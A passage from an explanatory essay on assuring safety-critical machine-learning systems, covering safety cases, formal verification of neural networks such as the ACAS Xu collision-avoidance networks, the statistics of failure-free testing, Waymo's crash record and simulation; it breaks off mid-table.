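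Bloomfield and Rushby propose judging the argument first and using probabilities only in a supporting role. Engineers check that each step is sound and deal with the defeaters. They can then estimate how strongly evidence supports a claim by comparing how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a safe car would pass a test 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one 80 percent. A pass is only about 1.2 times as likely for the safe car, so it is weak evidence. If the unsafe car would pass only 5 percent of the time, a pass is 19 times as likely for the safe car and is much stronger evidence.

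This avoids the worst effects of multiplication, but the estimates remain subjective. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) cites Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can express confidence. Engineers will in many cases simply judge confidence "adequate", according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. An assessor can examine the reasons for that judgement but cannot easily compare it with another team's.

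### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod case

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does.

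The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Most people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to stop this.

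Defenders of safety cases reply that Haddon-Cave criticised how people applied the method but did not conclude that they should abandon it. The fire risk had been in the design for decades, so other safety checks had missed it too. He recommended shorter documents that the people operating the aircraft could use, and proposed calling them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected that idea.

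Searching for defeaters answers Leveson more directly, because it makes looking for flaws part of the job. It will help only if someone has the time and incentive to look hard. A team that expects to succeed can choose defeaters it knows how to answer, and Chen and colleagues still list confirmation bias among the practical problems of Assurance 2.0. SMIRK had formal inspections, independent testers and peer review, yet the published results use the wrong limit for one requirement. An assessor rewarded for finding such errors would be a better safeguard than another section written by the developer.

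Leveson also objected that there was little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, and that criticism is still fair. Serious accidents are rare, and industries that adopt safety cases often change their regulators, equipment and training at the same time. For example, Britain's offshore oil industry began using safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also made many other changes. A fall in accidents would not show how much the safety cases contributed.

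The same is true of the alternatives: nobody has shown how much DO-178C's additional objectives reduce failures. That weakens the argument for replacing safety cases with a fixed list of tasks, but it is not evidence that safety cases work. The more modest argument for safety cases is that they let others examine the reasoning and find faults in it. Because Borg and colleagues published everything, an outsider can see the discrepancy over the 1 percent limit and the problem with construction workers.

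### What safety cases for frontier AI leave out

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has published outlines. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that this work uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the method.

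Their main objection is that developers concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Engineers judge an aircraft engine's safety by its final tests and by design decisions made years earlier to reduce particular hazards. A comparable safety case for an AI model would cover the choice of training data and methods, the safeguards at release, and monitoring until the model is withdrawn.

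They also find the hazard analysis weak. One influential proposal counts only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so it is unclear how to treat the same fault when it does less harm. Assurance specialists would expect developers to list the hazards, remove or reduce each one, and record who accepted the remaining risk. One outline links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument for why the tests are sufficient.

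Developers can fix some of these gaps now by keeping a list of hazards and explaining their reasoning. Making that list complete is harder, because they discover many of a general-purpose model's abilities only after training it. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for such models. Their example, which covers deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, shows how to organise the evidence but not how much would be enough.

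## What can be proved about a neural network

SMIRK's test results show only what its network did with the test images. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers define the set, such as every speed from 0 to 70 km/h, and the property, such as a braking command that never exceeds 100 percent. A verification tool then looks for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output violates the property. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it, even if the set is infinite. The tool may also run out of time and give no answer.

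### Why a proof can take so long

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. If engineers knew which ReLUs had positive inputs, they could write the network as linear equations, which standard methods can check quickly. But each ReLU has two states, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

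Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. Finding one is hard because ReLUs can imitate logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the following formula gives 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

It therefore computes "a or b or c". A standard problem called 3-SAT asks whether any choice of values satisfies all the statements in a list of this kind, and Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network. A method that always verified networks quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known method does. This result concerns the worst case, and many real problems are much easier.

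### A small proof by hand

Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1, and a tiny network calculates:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The aim is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic computes the range of each part in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows both ReLUs to output 1 together, which would require x₁ − x₂ to be both 1 and −1.

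Splitting the problem into two cases removes this impossible combination:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

So y ≤ 1 for every input, which proves that y ≤ 1.5. The bound of 1 is exact, because y = 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

### How tools handle larger networks

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers turn the network and the opposite of the property into a list of conditions, here including y > 1.5, and search for numbers that meet them all. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, starts with numbers that may break some of the ReLU conditions and repairs them one at a time, splitting on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

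Abstract interpretation follows a whole set of inputs through the network at once, using a simple shape that contains every possible value. Intervals are the simplest shape. Better ones also record how values depend on each other. In the example, write z for x₁ − x₂. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1) ÷ 2, and ReLU(−z) is never more than (−z + 1) ÷ 2. Adding the two gives:

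y ≤ (z + 1) ÷ 2 + (−z + 1) ÷ 2 = 1

The z cancels out, which proves the property without splitting. In a deep network, however, small overestimates build up from layer to layer and may make the final bound useless.

A branch-and-bound tool calculates a bound and, if it is too loose, splits the problem by dividing the range of an input or fixing the sign of a ReLU's input. Each part then has a tighter bound. The tool sets aside the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the others. Graphics processors can handle many parts at once, and the best tools in the field's annual competition work this way, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

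### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The designers had stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it might not fit in the memory of certified aircraft computers. Researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

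Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees a second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use according to its previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

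Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, simplified here:

| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder | Score for clear of conflict below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same as 1 | Clear of conflict never scores worst | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder just ahead and approaching | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
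| 4. Slower intruder just ahead, moving away | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | False | 11 |
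| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder after a strong left | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The times add up to about ten days, not counting the five timeouts. The researchers judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The failure of property 8 was a real disagreement with the original table and was to be fixed by retraining.

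Tools have since become much faster. In the 2026 competition, three of them settled all 186 cases in a slightly larger version of this test, with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

The properties are weaker than they may appear. Property 3 covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the aircraft flying almost head-on at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet a second. If they were at the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so the aircraft could collide even if the network satisfied property 3.

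### From correct advice to avoided collisions

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output from a network, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft move after each one. Engineers call an analysis that includes this motion "closed-loop".

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combined network verification with models of aircraft motion for two simplified systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. This kind of analysis can take a lot of computing time. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports that one study of HorizontalCAS took 227 processor-hours even with the speeds of both aircraft fixed.

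Bak and Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. They started from every possible collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards to see whether the system could have led to it. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid, which let them run the networks on each grid point instead of reasoning about the ReLUs. They also made the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

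Even so, they usually found a collision in less than a minute. The original networks, without rounding, also led to collisions. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

The rounded version of the networks was proved safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases, but it does not cover the original networks and checks for collisions only once a second. At 964 feet a second, the original networks caused a collision while the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. Random simulation would probably have missed it, because in 150 million simulated encounters of that type, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet a second.

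Engineers could instead try to prove that the networks always agree with the original table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that formal methods have given strong guarantees only for selected properties, and proposes joining the network to a lookup table that corrects its errors.

### What the 2026 competition found

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

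The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 proved, 47 false |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 proved, 77 unsolved |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36 false, 9 unsolved |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 proved |

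Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact verification is impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. The VGGNet16 results show that this is not a general limit, although some of those problems allowed changes to only one pixel. Levy and Perl recommend a statistical method that randomly changes an input and estimates how often the network fails. On the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates differed from exact results by less than 1 percent and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But the method assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, which is not always true, and it cannot rule out rare failures.

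Verification tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, and its developer reported a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one.

That count may miss false proofs, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and rely on another tool finding a counterexample to expose them. SobolBox only samples inputs, and its developer says its "proofs" are not mathematically sound, but 204 of them counted as correct. The organisers include some problems with known answers, and eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. An aircraft or car maker would need a similar check, or good evidence that its tool can be trusted.

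### Real-number proofs and rounded calculations

Many verification methods assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers. The computer in an aircraft or car rounds its calculations, which can change the network's answer when its top scores are very close. A property proved for exact numbers may therefore not hold on that computer.

The tools may round too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct result. Ladner and colleagues check counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks, and accept that borderline cases could give different results elsewhere.

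Engineers can deal with much of this problem by proving a property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, which requires a reliable limit on that error for the actual hardware. They can also use a tool designed to account for rounding, such as PyRAT. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by running the networks on every grid point they needed. Their results carry over to an aircraft if its computer rounds the same way as theirs.

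### Why camera networks are harder to specify

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write "the intruder is just ahead" as a range of numbers. The input to a pedestrian detector is an image, and nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. If engineers could write that formula, there would be little need to train a network. Proofs about ordinary software, including proofs written by AI, start from a specification, but the specification for a pedestrian detector lacks its most important part, a formal definition of which images contain a pedestrian.

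Researchers therefore usually start from an image that a person has labelled and try to prove that the network gives the same answer when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. In the vision-transformer problems, each of an image's 3,072 colour values can move up or down by one step out of 255. That allows up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, different images, which all look the same to a person. The set does not include an image in which the pedestrian has taken one step to the left.

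Such a proof is useful against sensor noise and some deliberate attacks, but it does not show that the network recognises pedestrians in general. If the network misreads the original image, the proof may show only that it misreads all the similar ones too.

Larger changes are also harder to prove safe. One network in the competition, trained to make proofs easier, classified 83.5 percent of its small test images correctly. Researchers could prove that its answer was correct and stable for 66 percent of the images when colour values could change by two steps. A similar network, trained to withstand eight steps, classified about 57 percent correctly, and its answer could be proved correct and stable for about 35 percent.

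### Stating the property in metres instead of pixels

One reply is to start with what the whole vehicle must do. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) first proves that a set of permitted actions keeps the vehicle safe for an unlimited time, then that the network always chooses one of them.

If a car is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres a second and can reduce that speed by 5 metres a second every second, it needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, the gap can shrink by another metre between decisions, so the car can continue at the same speed until the next decision only if the gap is more than 11 metres. Engineers can check this property on the network alone, and if it holds, the proof of safety applies to the network and car together.

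Most verification tools accept only linear conditions, but braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so Teuber and colleagues also developed a way to break nonlinear conditions into simpler ones. They proved that the network was safe for an unlimited time in some vertical collision-avoidance scenarios, and in others they identified all the regions where it was unsafe.

The method works when the network receives distances and speeds. If another network estimates those numbers from camera images, engineers still have to show that the estimates are accurate enough, so they need a model of how the scene produces the image.

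One competition benchmark uses a three-dimensional model of a room to calculate how each pixel could change as a camera moves. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 30 mph travels in less than a millionth of a second.

Another benchmark uses a second neural network as the camera model. This network takes the distance to a vehicle, plus four numbers representing other variations in the scene, and generates an image. The network under test then estimates the distance from that image. This lets engineers state the property in terms of distance, by requiring the estimate to stay within a certain range of the true value. α,β-CROWN proved the property for eight of the 21 problems and found counterexamples for 12.

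These proofs cover only images that the camera model can generate. If the model has never learned to produce low sun or a dirty lens, the real system could fail in those conditions even if a proof holds for every generated image. Engineers can look for such gaps only by comparing the model's images with real ones, so they still rely on testing.

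## What testing and operating experience can show

When engineers cannot prove that a network is safe, they rely on tests and operating records. How much they can conclude from a failure-free record depends on how rare failures must be.

### How long a system must run without failing

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in any hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e⁻ᵖⁿ. To have 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need a test so long that a system with rate p would have only a 5 percent chance of passing:

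e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less often than p times per hour takes about 3 ÷ p hours of testing without a failure. For aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, that is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century. If one failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 ÷ p hours, and if two occur, it rises to about 6.3 ÷ p.

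The 95 percent figure means that a system with an unacceptable failure rate would probably have failed the test. It does not mean that this system has a 95 percent chance of being acceptable, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be acceptable before the test.

Road deaths are more common than aviation catastrophes, but the test distances are still long. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system matches this rate would take about 272 million miles without a death. Some crashes kill more than one person, so fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths, at just over one per 100 million miles, and the equivalent distance without a fatal crash is about 295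 million miles. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives a rate of 1.02 deaths for the first half of 2026, which would raise the fatal-crash distance to nearly 320 million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, RAND, 2016) is the classic version of this calculation. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it found that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

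Showing that automated cars are better than human drivers takes much longer than showing that they are no worse. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent lower, RAND's method would require about 5 billion miles, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The same 100 cars would need more than two centuries to drive that far. Over that distance, one would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the automated cars, a difference only just too large to attribute to chance.

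### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot easily avoid this arithmetic. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the most promising shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but observing that trend takes far too long because the faults that matter at one failure in a billion hours show up so seldom.

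Another shortcut is redundancy. If two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers could test each version for 300,000 hours and multiply the two failure rates. Butler and Finelli objected that independence also needs evidence. If just one in a thousand of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second, the pair fails once in 100 million hours, ten times too often for a target of one failure in a billion hours. To rule that out, engineers would have to test the pair together for billions of hours, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

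Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after a test without failures. If that person starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that a system with t failure-free hours behind it will survive another s hours is:

t ÷ (t + s)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also looked at other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with earlier products, but concluded that it could not make up a difference that large.

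Both papers show that testing alone cannot establish such high reliability, not that systems this reliable don't exist. The arguments apply to conventional software too, which is one reason aviation standards rely so heavily on development assurance. Zhao and colleagues note that machine learning rules out most of the established methods, so developers have to rely more on testing. This reliance is less of a problem at lower integrity levels. For a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, 300,000 hours are enough, and a fleet of 100 aircraft would complete them in a year if each flew 3,000 hours.

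### How much a justified prior belief helps

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. Analysts therefore often choose a probability curve that is mathematically convenient, and when a test produces few or no failures, that choice can largely determine the answer.

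Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The method then uses whichever detailed belief consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

Take the claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. The engineering goal, ε, is a hundredth of that. When there are no deaths, the least favourable case puts all the doubt on a car that is only just worse than p, because such a car is the hardest bad one to catch. It puts all the confidence on a car that only just meets the goal. If θ is the confidence in the goal before testing, the distance needed is:

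n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

The 19 is there because 95 percent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident starts at 9 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong prior evidence therefore cuts RAND's 275 million miles to a quarter, while weak evidence makes the test longer. An assessor who starts with a prior belief of 95 percent, as in the last row, needs no road test, so any error in that figure carries over directly to the conclusion.

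A single death changes the result greatly. With 90 percent prior confidence, the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for tests with failures requires about 1.6 billion miles to support the same claim. The prior belief includes the possibility that the car is almost perfect, with a death rate as low as one in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so in the least favourable case a death is strong evidence that the car belongs to the bad 10 percent. Without any prior belief, the ordinary calculation would require about 435 million miles after one death.

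Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior belief on a simple conventional subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify in the usual way. The assessor could then ask how often similar subsystems, verified just as carefully, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This is a reasonable source of confidence, but few automated cars have been in service long enough to provide such a record. The road test can't confirm the belief either, because 69 million miles without a death are about as likely for a car 50 times safer than human drivers as for one 100 times safer. The method makes the statistical step sound, but the rest of the safety case must still justify the 90 percent, which is the hardest part.

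### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest published record of driverless travel. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

This comparison is observational. Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and estimated miles driven, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then weights that rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

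| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human drivers' injury figure includes an estimate for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction varies by city, from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco, and by type of crash. Waymo had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

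A separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, supports the main finding. It covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS could not make the same comparison for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

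Critics have raised several objections to comparisons like these:

- **Waymo may drive on easier streets.** The adjustment for location largely deals with this within each city. Quartz (2026) reports the related objection that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. That limits where the result applies, but it does not make the comparison on those roads unfair.
- **Companies and human drivers report crashes differently.** Waymo concentrates on injuries and airbags, which are harder to overlook than scratches, and IIHS reached a similar result after sorting the reports itself.
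- **Empty cars have nobody inside to injure.** This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.
- **The average human driver is a low standard.** A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for newer human-driven cars, and Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims. There is no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.
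- **The conditions may differ.** Waymo has not adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The five cities have little snow, and the analysis excludes freeways, where Waymo has since paused driverless rides.

Any error from the remaining gaps would have to be very large to reverse a difference of 82 percent. The record is strong evidence that, in the places and on the roads it covers, Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

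### What the same miles show about deaths

The record is much less informative about deaths. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the company could only just claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. With one death, the upper confidence limit would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately.

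Serious injuries offer indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. If the same share of these crashes were fatal for both, deaths would fall by a similar percentage. That is plausible for crashes caused by speeding or drunkenness, but a rare software fault could cause few injuries for years and then kill several people.

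Some developers also cite disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the car. These are far more common than crashes, so trends appear quickly. Zhao and colleagues argue that they are a poor measure of safety. Test drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger and sometimes miss a danger that passes harmlessly by luck. As the car improves, they may also pay less attention, which lowers the count without making the car safer. A falling trend is also weak evidence about the latest update, which may have made the car worse.

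### When past miles stop counting

All these calculations assume that the system being judged is the one that was tested. Waymo combines crashes from every version of its software, so its figures are averages across past versions, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version would need. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim above. If engineers are certain that the new version is no more dangerous, they need no further miles. If they are 99 percent sure, they need about 19 million more. If they are 80 percent sure, they need about 170 million more, which exceeds the original test. They could start again with 69 million miles only if they had independent grounds for 90 percent confidence in the new version itself.

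The same figures apply when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city. In both cases, engineers have to give a reason to think the old evidence still applies, because the miles driven cannot show this on their own.

The other main assumption is that runs fail independently. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure on one run can make failure on the next more or less likely. Suppose that after each failure, the next run has a 90 percent chance of failing. Failures then come in groups of ten on average. For the same overall failure rate p, these groups start a tenth as often as independent failures would occur, so a long stretch without failures is much more likely to happen by luck. Engineers would need about 30 ÷ p failure-free runs instead of 3 ÷ p.

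The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. If the log records only "four errors", all four could have been missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious attempts to use such coarse data can make unreliable software look acceptable.

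### What makes a simulation credible

Simulation can supply far more exposure than the road. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously and simulated more than 10 billion. Engineers can also skip the uneventful miles. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. If the car crashes in 5 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins, its estimated crash rate from this cause is:

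(5 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per mile

Those 10,000 short runs replace 100 million miles of driving. But the result is only as accurate as the estimate of how often cut-ins happen, which must come from real roads. If cut-ins are five times as frequent as estimated, the crashes they cause will be too.

The simulated car must also fail where the real one would. Engineers can check this by recreating recorded drives that they did not use to build the simulator, then comparing the simulated detections, missed objects and braking distances with the recorded ones. Agreement in ordinary traffic is not enough, because the simulator may still be wrong about hard braking, glare or a half-hidden pedestrian. Running more simulations reduces statistical uncertainty but does not correct these errors. SMIRK's simulated pedestrians all had the same radar signature, so no number of runs could have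 shown how the system would handle a person who reflected radar poorly.

Other road users are especially difficult to simulate because they react to the car. When a safety monitor makes a car brake, engineers can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so they have to reconstruct it. Salako and Muhammad warn that the reconstruction depends on the model and may not be definitive.

Waymo could not wait for fatal crashes to study, so it reconstructed past ones between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the car avoids many of the mistakes that kill people now. However, crashes between human drivers cannot include the new kinds that only an automated car would cause.

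Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at showing that they are rare. Engineers can investigate a simulated crash and check whether it could happen on a road. A simulated mile without a crash is evidence only if the simulator could have produced a crash.

### A proposal to certify networks by sampling

Levy and Perl want regulators to state in advance how often a neural network may fail and which disturbances it must tolerate. The developer would have to show by sampling that the network stays within the limit. Their example is a network that processes camera images in an automatic emergency braking system, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. They divide this limit among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs.

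The developer collects images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, applies random disturbances to each one and averages the estimated failure rates, using Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. This gives an upper limit on how often the stated disturbances turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The limit holds only if the images are representative and the scores are normally distributed, as the method assumes. Levy and Perl report no measurements from a real braking system.

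This limit leaves out some of the most important failures. The test starts with images that the network gets right, so a network that missed 5 percent of pedestrians in clear weather could still pass. The test also measures failures per image, while the target is per hour. If errors were independent, a network that processes 108,000 images an hour and fails on one in a billion would fail about once every 9,000 hours.

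The sample size is also impractical. To estimate a failure rate to within 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take more than 70 years at a billion images a second. Counting errors would require far fewer samples, since 4.6 billion independent samples without an error would support an upper limit of 10⁻⁹ at the same confidence.

The first half of the proposal is more persuasive. Road-vehicle standards let carmakers choose their own acceptance criteria, whereas Levy and Perl would make a public authority choose the number and defend it. That would be worthwhile even if developers used a different statistical method.

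### Estimating performance in each situation

An overall failure rate can hide poor performance in conditions such as low sun. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore proposes dividing the operating domain into situations, such as a rainy night, and keeping a separate estimate for each. Developers could collect the data in "shadow mode", in which the network runs in a vehicle but does not control it.

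They tested the idea on a network that detects people in images from a large driving data set:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
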